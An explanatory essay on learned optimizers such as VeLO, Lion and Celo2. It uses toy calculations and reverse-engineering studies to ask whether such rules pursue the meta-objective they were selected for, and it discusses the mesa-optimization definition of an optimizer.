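# Do learned optimizers pursue the objective they were selected for?

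## What is a learned optimizer, and how is it selected?

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that trains other neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function makes few errors at some task, such as naming the object in a picture or predicting the next word of a text. The optimizer is the rule that turns information about the current errors into changes to the weights. People designed nearly all the optimizers in everyday use, including gradient descent, momentum and Adam. A learned optimizer does the same job, but an automatic search sets its internal numbers. The search tries different settings, scores each one by how well the networks trained with it perform, and moves toward settings that score better.

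Engineers want such rules because training is expensive and a better rule makes it cheaper. A learned optimizer reduces errors, and it has its present form because settings that reduced errors scored well. One can take this to mean either that low error is the optimizer's goal, or that it was the goal of the people who set up the search and the optimizer is just the product of that search.

### Loss, gradient and update rule

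The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network is. Suppose a network has only one weight, x, and its loss is ½ax², where a is a fixed positive number. The loss is zero at x = 0 and rises on both sides. It rises more steeply when a, the curvature, is larger.

The gradient, g, is the slope of the loss at the current weight, x. Here g = ax. A positive gradient means that slightly increasing x would increase the loss, so x should decrease. A network with a billion weights has a billion such slopes, and in practice software computes them on a small random batch of data, which makes them noisy.

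An update rule says what to do with the gradient. The oldest one, gradient descent, subtracts a multiple of it:

x ← x − θg

The multiplier θ is the step size, or learning rate, and changing it changes the result of the same update rule. If the weight x starts at 1 and a = 3, the loss is 1.5 and the gradient is 3. With θ = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.7 and the loss falls to 0.735. With θ = ⅓, the weight moves to zero. With θ = 1, it overshoots to −2 and the loss rises to 6.

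Since g = ax, each step multiplies x by (1 − θa) and the loss by (1 − θa)². *Why Momentum Really Works*, an essay on Distill, derives the same result for any number of weights. Along suitably chosen axes, each component of the error shrinks by its own factor, independently of the others.

Later hand-designed rules also use earlier gradients. Momentum follows a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one alone. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that every weight gets its own effective step size. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly at each step. These rules fit in a few lines of code, but users still have to tune the learning rate for each new task.

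### The two loops

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, describe the move from a fixed rule to a learned one as a substitution. In place of θg they put a more flexible function:

new weight = old weight − U(g, …; θ)

In gradient descent, U is θg and θ is one number, while in a learned optimizer U is a neural network and θ is the set of that network's own weights. The dots are other inputs available during training, such as the current value of the weight, averages of past gradients, the loss, or the time elapsed. PyLO's *Background*, the introduction to a software library for learned optimizers, describes one common design. The program rescales these inputs for a given weight and feeds them to a network of two or three small layers, which outputs a direction and a magnitude. The change to the weight is the direction times an exponential of the magnitude, up to fixed constants.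 The same small network usually runs separately for every weight, so it can train models of any size.

A learned optimizer involves two training loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains a model on a task for a set number of steps, called its horizon. This changes the model's weights but not the optimizer's parameters, θ. In the outer loop, called meta-training, a second procedure scores the finished run and adjusts θ. The score is the meta-objective. After meta-training, θ is frozen, and people who download the optimizer run only the inner loop, which does not compute the meta-objective.

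The one-weight example shows both loops in full. Suppose that the inner tasks are ½ax² with a = 1 or a = 3, equally often, that every run starts at x = 1, and that the rule is x ← x − θg. The meta-objective is the mean loss at the end of the run. With a horizon of one step, this score is

½ [ ½(1 − θ)² + (3/2)(1 − 3θ)² ]

The best θ would be 1 for the flat task alone (a = 1) and ⅓ for the steep task alone. Setting the derivative of the mean loss to zero gives θ = 5/14 ≈ 0.357, which is close to the steep task's best value because a wrong step size raises the loss far more on that task. One step with this θ reduces the mean loss from 1 to 0.107.

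Calculus solves this toy problem in one line. A real learned optimizer has no usable formula for its score, so the search has to work by trial and error. Suppose θ is currently 0.30. The search runs both tasks with θ at 0.31 and again at 0.29, which gives mean final losses of 0.1227 and 0.1387. The larger value did better, so the search moves θ up and repeats the process until neither direction helps. Evolution strategies, the method that produced VeLO, work in essentially this way. For an optimizer with many weights, the procedure nudges all of them at once in a random direction and in the opposite direction, trains a model with each version, and averages the results over many such pairs.

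The result depends on the length of the run. For T steps, the same calculation gives θ = (1 + k)/(1 + 3k), where k = 9^(1/(2T − 1)).

| Horizon | Selected θ | Factor on x per step, a = 1 | Factor on x per step, a = 3 | Diverges for a above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.357 | 0.643 | −0.071 | 5.6 |
| 2 steps | 0.425 | 0.575 | −0.276 | 4.7 |
| 10 steps | 0.486 | 0.514 | −0.458 | 4.1 |
| very long | approaches 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

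After one step at θ = 0.357, the steep task is nearly solved, and almost all the remaining loss comes from the flat one. With more steps, the best step size slows the steep task down a little to speed the flat one up, and in the limit both losses shrink at the same rate. This limit agrees with the general formula in *Why Momentum Really Works*, which gives the best fixed step size for long runs as 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvature, here 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5. No single step size is best for every number of steps. The rule selected for two steps leaves a mean loss of 0.032 after two steps, against 0.043 for the one-step rule, but after a single step it leaves 0.140, against 0.107.

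Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found a much larger effect in the same direction. When they tuned learning rates on real image data to minimize the loss after 100 steps, they got values several orders of magnitude too small for a full training run. Their effect, unlike the toy's, requires noisy gradients. A small step size damps the jitter along steep directions, which lowers the loss at once, but it nearly stops progress along flat directions. The toy has no noise, and its θ shifts only because one fixed value has to work for two curvatures throughout the run.

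The last column of the table follows from the factor (1 − θa). Once a exceeds 2/θ, that factor is below −1, and every step sends x to the opposite side, further out than before. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reviews this textbook limit, then shows that real networks behave more mildly. In its experiments with plain gradient descent on a full dataset, the largest curvature tended to climb to about 2 divided by the step size and then hover there, while the loss fluctuated over short stretches but fell over long ones. A real network's curvature changes as its weights move, but in the toy example a is fixed, so a rule past its limit diverges.

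### VeLO

VeLO, short for versatile learned optimizer, came out of Google Research in November 2022. It was meant to be a single update rule that could train almost any network without tuning. It remains the reference case, and in February 2026 Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky still described it in *Celo2* as the most powerful learned optimizer to date. Metz and colleagues trace the idea of learning an update rule to 1992 work by Samy Bengio and others, who learned simple rules for simple networks, and credit Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues with reviving it for deep learning in 2016.

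A network's weights are grouped into tensors, blocks of numbers that typically belong to one layer. For each tensor, VeLO runs one copy of a 512-unit LSTM, a type of network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. For each individual weight in the tensor, it runs a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. The LSTM produces the tiny network's weights by outputting coefficients that blend a bank of weight sets learned during meta-training. It also outputs a number that scales the step for the whole tensor. The LSTM can therefore give its tensor a different update rule at each step.

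VeLO puts the heavier computation in the LSTM because the LSTM runs less often. At every step, a model with 100 million weights needs 100 million evaluations of the tiny network, but only one evaluation of the LSTM per tensor. Even so, VeLO took about 46 times as long per weight as plain gradient descent in its developers' measurements. For very large models, where computing the gradients takes most of the compute, they estimated an overhead of only about 2%.

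Besides the gradient itself, VeLO uses running averages of the gradient over three time spans and of the squared gradient, much as Adam does, and a compressed version of the squared gradients borrowed from Adafactor, another hand-designed optimizer. The LSTM for each tensor receives summary statistics of these, along with the tensor's number of dimensions. It also receives the training loss, averaged over ten time spans and converted into signals that are near −1 when the loss is falling, near 0 when it is flat, and near 1 when it is diverging. The user must specify in advance how many steps the run will last, and the LSTM receives numbers encoding how much of the run has passed. Before the LSTMs compute anything, a pooling operation mixes information across all the tensors, so the update to one layer can depend on the state of the others.

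For meta-training, Metz and colleagues built a generator of inner tasks. It produced image classifiers, image compressors and language models of many kinds, with random widths, depths, datasets and starting weights, and even some tasks that consisted of training other learned optimizers. Further random changes made the tasks odder still, for instance by delaying the gradients or lowering the numerical precision. Each estimate of how to change θ then went through the following steps:

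1. A worker machine fetched the current θ and drew a random perturbation.
2. It trained the same model twice, once with the perturbation added to θ and once with it subtracted, from identical starting weights and on identical batches of data.
3. It ran both to the end and compared the training losses there, final loss being the meta-objective that the developers had picked.
4. It sent the resulting estimate to a central machine, which combined tens of thousands of them and updated θ. The update rule at this outermost level was Adam.

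A tiny change in θ can alter the whole course of a training run, so the score is an extremely jagged function of θ. The random perturbations also help with this, because averaging over them smooths the score enough for a search to follow. Losses on different tasks come in different units, so the developers rescaled each task's estimate to the same length before averaging. They note that after this rescaling, the process no longer minimizes any well-defined overall score. The phrase "the objective it was selected for" is therefore less precise for VeLO than for the toy, where one can write the objective down.

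The selection was also partly manual. Meta-training took about four weeks on up to roughly 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, many of them idle chips around the world, for a total of about 4,000 TPU-months. The team had the resources for only one such run and adjusted it as it went. They watched the results on a set of test tasks, went back to an earlier version when some of these began to diverge, and shifted the mix toward larger models. When VeLO did badly on long runs, they raised the maximum horizon from 20,000 to 200,000 steps. Metz and colleagues call their procedure ad hoc and hard to replicate.

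VeLO's main result comes from 83 test tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. VeLO ran once per task with no tuning, and it beat 15 hand-designed optimizers on every task, even with each of them using the best of 15 learning rates. Adam with a tuned learning rate took more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss on about half of the tasks, and over sixteen times as many on more than 14% of all the tasks. The team also tested a stronger baseline, NAdamW, a variant of Adam with many settings, and searched 1,000 configurations of it per task. VeLO's single run beat the best of these configurations on more than 85% of the tasks.

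These test tasks resembled the ones used in meta-training, and VeLO did much worse in an independent test on less similar tasks. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. VeLO did not consistently beat them on training or validation loss, and it did not train faster. The number of steps that the user declares in advance also needed tuning. On one workload VeLO reached the target loss only when the declared length was 75% of the real budget, and on another only when it was the full budget. VeLO is therefore a very good optimizer for small models like those it was meta-trained on, but there is much weaker evidence that it is good in general.

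### The field in 2026

Most training still uses hand-designed rules. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard for training language models. Its main rival, Muon, is also hand-designed. Muon treats each matrix of weights as a whole, while AdamW treats each weight separately. Developers have used Muon for frontier models such as the Kimi K2 line. Which of the two is better depends on what is measured. According to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon consistently reaches a lower loss in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, which uses general text. With enough pretraining data, however, the models trained with AdamW perform better after further training on a narrower task.

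Learned optimizers now take very little compute to make. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on four small image tasks, and it stays stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Part of the saving comes from learning only the update rule and leaving the step size to the user. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, needed under seven GPU-hours to meta-train optimizers that beat AdamW and have a mixed record against Muon. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) has 37,389 parameters and took 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train. It computes only how to mix averages of past gradients into each update. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning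 Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, also reports an update rule produced by meta-training.

In October 2026, *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach, putting an AI agent in charge of a training run, where it follows the loss curves and rewrites the optimizer's source code during the run. The paper points out that other optimizers, whether designed by people or found by a search, run unchanged until training ends and adapt only in ways set beforehand. This is true of both the toy rule and VeLO, even with all of VeLO's inputs.

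### Pursuing a low loss, or shaped by one

The number 0.357 in the earlier rule x ← x − 0.357g clearly reflects how the rule was selected. Someone who knew the rest of the setup, including the two curvatures, could work out from this number that the runs lasted one step. The rule lowers the loss every time on the tasks in that setup, and it contains 0.357 rather than another number because 0.357 gave the lowest mean final loss.

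On a task with a = 6, which is above the limit of 5.6 for this θ, each step multiplies x by −1.143. The loss therefore grows by about 31% a step, from 3 to 3.92, then 5.12, then 6.68. The rule still subtracts 0.357 times the gradient. Its inputs include neither the loss nor the score used to select it. VeLO is a harder case, since it does receive the loss, keeps a memory, and can change its updates when the loss starts to climb. But its θ is also fixed, and came from a search that ended before anyone used the optimizer. Does such a rule pursue a low loss, or was it only shaped by a search for one?

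## What does a learned update rule compute?

Nobody can tell from a learned optimizer's weights alone what it does with a gradient. But it is small for a neural network, and researchers can feed it any gradients they like and record the updates it produces. Groups that have analyzed these rules mostly found techniques that people had already invented, along with a few new ones.

### Taking four rules apart

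The most detailed study is *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2021), which trained learned optimizers on four tasks and analysed the best one for each. The simplest task was linear regression, where the loss is a bowl with a different curvature in each direction. The second was minimising the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function with two variables and a narrow curved valley. The other two were training a neural network with 8,577 weights to separate two interleaved crescents of points ("two moons") and one with 82,250 weights to classify handwritten digits (MNIST). Only the MNIST task had noisy gradients.

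All four rules have the same form. Each weight x of the model has its own internal state h, a list of numbers, and at every step the rule computes

h ← F(h, g)

x ← x + w·h

F is a gated recurrent unit, a network similar to the LSTM in VeLO. It combines the old state with the new gradient g. The readout w is a fixed list of numbers that converts the state into a change in x. Meta-training sets both F and w. Momentum also has this form, with a single number as its state: h ← βh + g, then x ← x − θh.

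The rule's only input is the gradient, so it has no information about the loss, the step number or its weight's position in the network. The meta-objective was the average training loss over a 200-step run. On that measure, each learned rule beat momentum, Adam and RMSProp (a relative of Adam without the momentum), even though the researchers had tried 2,500 settings for these three optimizers on each task. On linear regression, momentum kept lowering the loss late in the run, but the learned rule won because its loss was lower early on.

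To see what a rule does at a given moment, the researchers held h fixed and plotted the change in x against the gradient. For gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum moves the line up or down depending on past gradients, and RMSProp makes it steeper or flatter. Gradient clipping, commonly used to limit the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. The researchers could then compare the learned rules' plots with these.

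To see how the state changes over time, they looked for fixed points, which are states that F leaves unchanged as long as the gradient stays at some set value, usually zero. They found them numerically, by searching for an h that makes F(h, g) as close to h as possible. Near a fixed point, F is almost linear. A table of numbers, the Jacobian, then describes how each component of the new state depends on each component of the old one. This table has eigenvectors, which are directions in which the state evolves without mixing with the others, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, the factor by which the state is multiplied at each step. Along one of these directions, with position v and eigenvalue β, the rule becomes

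v ← βv + αg + constant

This is the momentum formula, with α as the learning rate. The eigenvalue β determines how long a gradient affects later updates. The effect halves in about 7 steps with β = 0.9 and in about 69 with β = 0.99. A state with many components could keep many running averages of past gradients at once, but one or two directions produced nearly all of the update on the first three tasks, while several contributed on MNIST.

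One of the rules for linear regression was a neural network that had learned only momentum. It performed exactly as well as the best-tuned momentum. A single direction accounted for almost all of the network's behaviour, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues reproduced almost perfectly by running that direction alone. The eigenvalue and learning rate in that direction matched the best momentum settings for this family of tasks, which a person can also calculate with algebra. With more meta-training, the rule changed and began to outperform momentum.

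### Clipping and adaptation

Away from the fixed points, F is no longer linear. An invented rule with only one number as its state shows what this can do:

h ← tanh(0.9h + g), then x ← x − 0.1h

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so this rule is ordinary momentum with β = 0.9 for small gradients and clips large ones. Starting from h = 0, a gradient of 0.1 moves x by 0.01, while a gradient of 10 moves it by only 0.1.

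The trained rules level off in the same way, though how much depends on the task. On linear regression, nearly all the gradients fell in the straight part of the curve. On the Rosenbrock function, where a step out of the valley can land on a very steep slope, the learned rule used the flat part much more. On MNIST the curve bends back, so a very large gradient produces a smaller update than a moderately large one. The researchers saw this bend repeatedly with different random seeds but could not explain what purpose it serves.

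The invented rule also adapts its learning rate. If the gradient stays at 1 for a while, h settles near 0.95. The slope of the update curve at zero gradient is then about 0.05, half its value when h = 0. A run of large gradients thus makes the rule less sensitive to the next one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this effect in the trained rules by looking for fixed points with the gradient held at nonzero values. These points form an S-shaped curve. Persistent large gradients move the state toward one end or the other, where the learning rate is lower. The mechanism is new, but the effect is similar to that of RMSProp, which divides by a running average of gradient size.

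Each rule's lowest learning rate was close to the best fixed rate for momentum on the same task. The researchers suggest that momentum has to use a rate that is safe even for the largest gradients, whereas the learned rule can take bigger steps when gradients are small. That would explain part of the learned rule's advantage.

The MNIST rule also used lower learning rates for biases (the constants that a network adds at each unit) than for other weights, and higher rates for later layers than for earlier ones. It has no input that identifies the layer, but typical gradient sizes differ between layers and could indicate which layer a weight is in. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation.

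### Schedules

People who train networks often raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it for the rest of the run. The four learned rules receive no information about time, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked whether the state could track time by itself. They gave the rules a gradient of zero at every step. The state still moved from its starting point toward a fixed point, and on two of the tasks the effective learning rate clearly rose and then fell as it did. The weight x did not move, because the state was changing in directions that do not affect the output of the readout w.

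| Task | Fixed points at zero gradient | Response to large gradients | Schedule at zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | One | Almost linear | Warm-up, then decay |
| Rosenbrock | One | Strong levelling off | None clear |
| Two moons | One | Levels off | None clear |
| MNIST | A line of them | Bends back | Warm-up, then decay |

On linear regression and MNIST, part of the rule is a timer that helps make steps large at first and small later. It runs the same way when there is no gradient, and so no information about the task. Someone watching a normal run might therefore mistake the timer's effect for the rule slowing down near a solution. The timing comes from meta-training, where every run lasted 200 steps. In a real run, gradients also change the rule's state, so the timer accounts for only some of the change in step size.

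VeLO needs an internal timer less because it receives the fraction of the run completed as an input. Metz and colleagues varied the declared length of a run from 1,000 to 10,000 steps on two tasks, and each time the loss dropped sharply just before the end. They also recorded the size of VeLO's steps on three small models. The steps grew quickly at the start and then shrank gradually, although nobody had programmed this schedule. Within a single model, step sizes for different tensors differed by up to six orders of magnitude. None of the hand-designed optimizers they examined produced a comparable spread.

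They also warn that rules selected for final loss can leave the loss flat for part of a run, or in extreme cases let it rise. This apparent trade of a worse result now for a better one later does not require foresight in the rule. Smaller steps damp the jitter from noisy gradients, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, so a simple hand-written step-size schedule can produce the same curve.

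All of this describes VeLO's behavior rather than how it computes its updates. Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering VeLO among their open questions, and there still seems to be no published analysis of its LSTM comparable to the work on the four small rules.

### Rules short enough to print

Another way to find out what a learned rule computes is to replace it with a formula. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, ran an LSTM optimizer on small image classifiers and recorded its inputs and outputs. A search program then looked for an equation that gave the same outputs from the 20 most recent gradients. One result was

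change in x = 0.013 · e^(−0.835 · asinh(t)) · [erfc(sinh(g) + S) − 1]

Here t is the step number and S is a weighted sum of the recent gradients, each passed through tanh. The first part is a learning rate that decays from step 10 to about a seventh of that value by step 100. S acts as momentum. The part in square brackets always lies between −1 and 1, so it clips the update. These techniques also turned up in the fixed-point analysis, which used a completely different method.

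For a later rule in the same paper, the equation reproduced only 88% of the variation in the network's outputs (an R² of 0.88). Some of the gap may be due to the method, which scored only 0.89 on Adam, whose formula the researchers knew. On a task that the rules had not been trained on, the equation for that later rule gave a loss of 0.09, against 0.08 for the network itself. The difference was larger for one of the LSTM optimizers, where the equation gave a loss of 0.33 and the network 0.19, though results varied a lot between runs. A formula fitted in this way could also miss something the network does only rarely.

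With Lion there is no such doubt, because the learned rule is itself a short program. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over programs instead of network weights. They began with copies of AdamW and made random changes, such as inserting a line, deleting one or altering a constant. Programs that trained small models well became the parents of further variants. The score was accuracy on validation data (examples kept out of training) or, for language models, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, and the whole effort took about 3,000 TPU-days. In mathematical notation, with its default constants, Lion is

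c = 0.9m + 0.1g

x ← x − η · (sign(c) + λx)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Lion keeps a running average m of the gradients, mixes in the current gradient, and uses only the sign of the result. Every weight therefore moves up or down by the same amount η, apart from the small weight decay term λx that AdamW also applies. People still set η and λ.

The search produced a messier program than the published version of Lion. It applied an arcsine to the gradient, which made no difference to quality, and computed a hyperbolic cosine that was never used. The researchers removed both by hand, so the published version is partly their work. Earlier hand-designed optimizers had already used signs, and *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that a separate evolutionary search found the idea again, combined with parts of Adam.

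### Steps that gradient descent would not take

*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) reports that, unlike gradient descent, an LSTM optimizer moves weights partly in directions that leave the network's output unchanged. In many networks, for example, one can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out of it without changing the output. The loss is flat in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it. The learned rule made such moves most of all at the start of training, when the loss was falling fastest. When the researchers repeated meta-training with a penalty on these moves, the resulting optimizers were much slower.

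They suggest that the rule may be moving to a place with a similar loss but a steeper slope, which would be a better starting point for the next step. Working out in advance where such places are would be a kind of planning. But Lion, a three-line rule that does no planning, makes the same kind of move. Suppose the output depends only on the product of two weights, currently 1 and 2. Their gradients are then in the ratio 2 to 1, so a gradient step has no component in the flat direction, along which the loss stays the same. Lion changes both weights by the same amount, so its step does have a component in that direction. The penalty experiment shows that these moves help, but not why. A shorter paper, *Investigation into Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers (Student Abstract)* (Sobotka and Šimánek, 2024), also stresses that the learned rule filters out rare, extreme gradient noise far more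 strongly than Adam does.

More recent work has done little to explain how the larger rules work. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) examines the momentum, step sizes and randomness of its own learned optimizers, but cautions that strong claims about their behaviour are difficult because they are black boxes. In 2026, Choi and colleagues intervened partway through training, replacing their optimizer's learned weighting of past gradient averages with equal weights. On a small image classifier, this raised the average training loss by 16% to 17%. When they also fixed the overall step scale, the increase was 37% in one case and 71.5% in another. On a larger model with the scale fixed, all three runs with learned weights finished, and all three with equal weights diverged. The learned weighting therefore helps training, though the experiment does not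 show how the network produces it.

### Is the objective represented inside?

These studies found nothing inside a learned update rule that represents the meta-objective. Lion certainly has no such representation, because its whole program can be read and no variable in it holds validation accuracy or perplexity, the measures the search used to score it. This is nearly as certain for the linear regression rule that turned out to be momentum, because one running average reproduces almost everything it does. For the other small rules, the evidence is good but incomplete. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they lack an overall picture of how the mechanisms fit together, and their methods were not designed to look for a stored estimate of the loss.

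No one found a rule that compares candidate updates. Each rule turns its inputs into one update and applies it. The optimizer of Choi and colleagues comes closest, since it weighs several gradient averages against each other. But it weighs them using statistics such as their size and how well they line up with the current weights, and nothing in its design requires it to estimate how each would change the loss. Its meta-objective was the loss on held-out data, which the optimizer never receives.

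It is a little less clear whether learned update rules make predictions. Gradients often change slowly, so momentum, a running average of past gradients, can serve as a rough forecast of the next one, both in Adam and in a learned rule. However, this forecast is the same whatever update the rule is about to make, so it cannot help the rule choose between updates. By contrast, the reinforcement-learning rule discovered by Oh and colleagues produces explicit predictions.

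Many of these rules are also very small. The per-weight network that Moudgil and colleagues describe as a standard design has fewer than 200 parameters, which leaves little room for a model of how training will go. But size alone does not show whether a rule contains such a model, and VeLO is much bigger.

VeLO was selected for a low final loss and receives the training loss, but this does not show that it contains that objective. Metz and colleagues designed its loss-trend signals to be independent of the loss's scale, so a fall from 5 to 4 gives about the same signal as a fall from 0.5 to 0.4. From these signals, the LSTM can detect that the loss is falling but not how low it is.

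Even a direct reading of the loss would give an update rule information only about the present. For example, a hand-written rule might halve the learning rate whenever the loss has risen for ten steps. This is a sensible response to the loss, but nothing in the rule represents the loss at the end of the run, and only the person who wrote it preferred one final loss to another. VeLO may likewise use the loss trend as a cue for when to change its steps. Receiving the trend does not show that VeLO's objective is to lower the loss, just as receiving the fraction of the run completed, another of its inputs, does not show that its objective is to reach the end.

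To represent the final loss, VeLO would need an internal quantity that tracks it, and its updates would have to depend on that quantity. The LSTM has a memory, so it could in principle add up the loss trends and estimate how far the loss has fallen, or even how far it will fall. Feeding it a false loss trend while leaving the gradients unchanged would show whether it uses the trends at all. To show that it represents the final loss, researchers would also have to find the internal estimate, change it, and see whether the updates change to match.

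## Which objective could a learned optimizer be pursuing?

A learned optimizer could be pursuing any of several objectives, and researchers need to specify which one they mean before looking for it. The candidates are easy to confuse because a good training run satisfies most of them at once. The optimizer might pursue a low inner loss on its current task. It might pursue its meta-objective, which could be the loss at the end of the run, the average loss over the run, or the loss on validation data. It might pursue good results across all the tasks used in meta-training, or the fast and useful training that its designers wanted. Or it might pursue a proxy that correlated with good scores during meta-training, such as small weights or a fixed schedule of step sizes.

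### The scores used in meta-training

Let L(t) be the training loss after t steps of a run that lasts T steps. The two most common meta-objectives are

final loss = L(T)

average loss = [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)] / T

With VeLO, Metz and colleagues found that scoring the final loss led to lower losses than scoring the average loss over the run, and they believed that users usually care most about the end of a run. Most earlier work and Moudgil and colleagues' work on Celo2 used the average. Huang and colleagues write the general problem with a sum of the losses. The sum and the average select the same θ when all runs are the same length, but the sum gives longer runs more weight when lengths vary.

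Both formulas also work with validation loss. *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023) describes scoring on training data as the convention, but also tries validation loss. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) calls being able to use validation loss a particular strength of learned optimizers, but uses training loss to keep its experiments simple.

Other scores are less standard. Choi and colleagues divide the held-out loss after each step by its value at the start of the scored stretch and add up the results, which makes tasks with large and small losses count about equally. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) describes scoring by the squared distance between the final weights and a known solution. *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (2020) compares training and validation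 scores mathematically, and assigns a bad score to any run whose weights grow past a set size.

The earlier toy tasks, with curvatures a = 1 and a = 3, show how much this choice matters. For runs of two steps, the best θ is as follows.

| Meta-objective | Score for one run | Selected θ | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | L(T) | 0.425 | VeLO |
| Average loss | [L(1) + … + L(T)] / T | 0.374 | Celo2 and most earlier work |
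| Summed relative loss | [L(1) + … + L(T)] / L(0) | 0.425 | Choi and colleagues, with held-out loss |
| Squared distance to the solution | x² after step T | 0.458 | An option in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* |

Two different scores select almost the same rule: θ is 0.4254 for the final loss and 0.4253 for the summed relative loss. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that one cannot always infer from a rule which score selected it. Doubling a score also does not change which θ is best. Identifying a rule's meta-objective therefore requires the record of its meta-training.

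### A procedure with two arguments

Gradient descent can be written as a function of two arguments, GD(f, o), where f is the model to optimize and o is the objective. Without o, there is no gradient. Fixing o gives a different procedure, GDₒ, which takes only a starting model and lowers that one objective. People call both procedures "gradient descent" because a training run normally keeps the same loss throughout. Of the two, only GDₒ has a built-in objective, and whoever chose o supplied it.

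A learned optimizer takes gradients of whatever loss the user computes, so it can lower the error of an image classifier or a language model. If a user reverses the sign of every gradient, the toy rule multiplies x by (1 + θa) at each step and the loss climbs, even though the rule has not changed. Low inner loss is therefore a well-defined objective for a rule together with a task, but the frozen rule alone does not specify which loss to lower.

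The meta-objective does not fill this gap, because it scores θ, which no longer changes after meta-training, and the deployed rule never receives that score. However, the meta-objective can be restated for a single run as "make the loss on this task low at the last step". A rule could in principle pursue that, because its updates affect the final loss.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimization for the case where a learned model is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They ask what the learned model's objective will be and how it will differ from the loss used to train the model. This question applies to a procedure like GDₒ, which has a fixed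 objective of its own, but not to a rule that receives a new loss with every task.

One reply is that this standard is too strict. A system that reliably optimizes whatever people give it seems to count as an optimizer, and people also take on goals that others give them. One could also define a fixed objective with a blank for the loss, such as "lower whichever loss these gradients come from". That description is clear enough, but it fits ordinary gradient descent equally well, so meta-training cannot be what gives a rule this objective.

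### When the gradients and the score come apart

In most experiments, the inner loss and the meta-objective favor similar behavior. Three studies from Google Brain are more informative because the optimizer's inputs and its score came from different sources.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, meta-trained the same small network in two ways to optimize image classifiers with about 20,000 weights. They scored one version on the classifiers' average training loss and the other on their average validation loss, but gave both only gradients of the training loss. The first version lowered training loss faster than tuned hand-designed optimizers but did poorly on test images. The second reached a lower test loss than the hand-designed optimizers. Both versions had the same form and the same kinds of inputs,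 so the difference between them came from the loss used to score them. Saying that a learned optimizer lowers the loss whose gradients it receives is therefore a good description of the first version but an incomplete one of the second.

In *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise* (2019), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues made the meta-objective differ more from the training loss. Their optimizer trained a classifier on clean images, while the meta-objective measured the classifier's loss on validation images with random noise added to every pixel. On images with the same amount of noise, the resulting classifiers beat ones that Adam had trained directly on noisy images. They also meta-trained an optimizer on seven kinds of image corruption and tested it on two others. It did better than an optimizer selected on clean validation images when tested on frosted-glass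 blur, but not on fog.

A toy example shows how a rule can do well on a validation loss it never receives as input. Suppose the training loss is ½x² and the validation loss is ½(x − 0.2)². Each meta-training run starts at x = 1 and takes one gradient step on the training loss. The best step size for the validation loss is θ = 0.8, which moves x to 0.2. A second step with the same rule moves x to 0.04, which lowers the training loss from 0.02 to 0.0008 but raises the validation loss from 0 to 0.0128. The step size reflects the gap between the two losses in meta-training, and the rule has no way to find the lowest validation loss in a longer run.

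The third study has no inner loss. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, meta-trained a rule that changes a network's weights using unlabelled data. They scored the rule by fitting a linear model to the network's features for a few labelled examples and checking the model's predictions on other examples. The labels and the score were used only in meta-training.

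"Low inner loss" is not a candidate objective for this rule. The two-argument view also fits it less well, because users do not supply an objective. The rule's job is always to produce useful features, so it looks more like GDₒ with o built in. Yet when people apply the rule, nothing computes how useful the features are. Knowing that the rule is good for producing useful features does not settle whether it pursues that objective.

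### All tasks at once, and what the designers wanted

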